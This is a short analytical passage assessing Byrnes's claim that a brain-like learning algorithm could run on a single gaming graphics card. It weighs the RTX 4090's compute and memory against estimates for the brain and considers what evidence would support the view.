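The human brain is evidence for Byrnes's view that an algorithm can learn a great deal from little data. His estimate of the processing power needed is also plausible. The graphics card he had in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, does nearly 10^14 ordinary operations per second, which is within Carlsmith's range for the brain. Memory is a bigger difficulty. The card has 24 gigabytes, and storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 4,000 times as much. Byrnes's estimate can be right only if most of what the synapses store is redundant or isn't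 needed for intelligence. That is possible, since a person knows far fewer facts than a language model stores, but nobody has shown how to separate the useful part from the rest.

The progress of language models counts against his claim that they can't reach human level, though he expected them to keep improving for a while. It is much weaker evidence about whether a brain-like program could run on a gaming computer. The experiments on algorithms give him little support, though they tested only methods that people have already discovered. Better evidence for his view would be a small system that learned from about as much experience as a child has and could then solve unfamiliar problems as well as the child.
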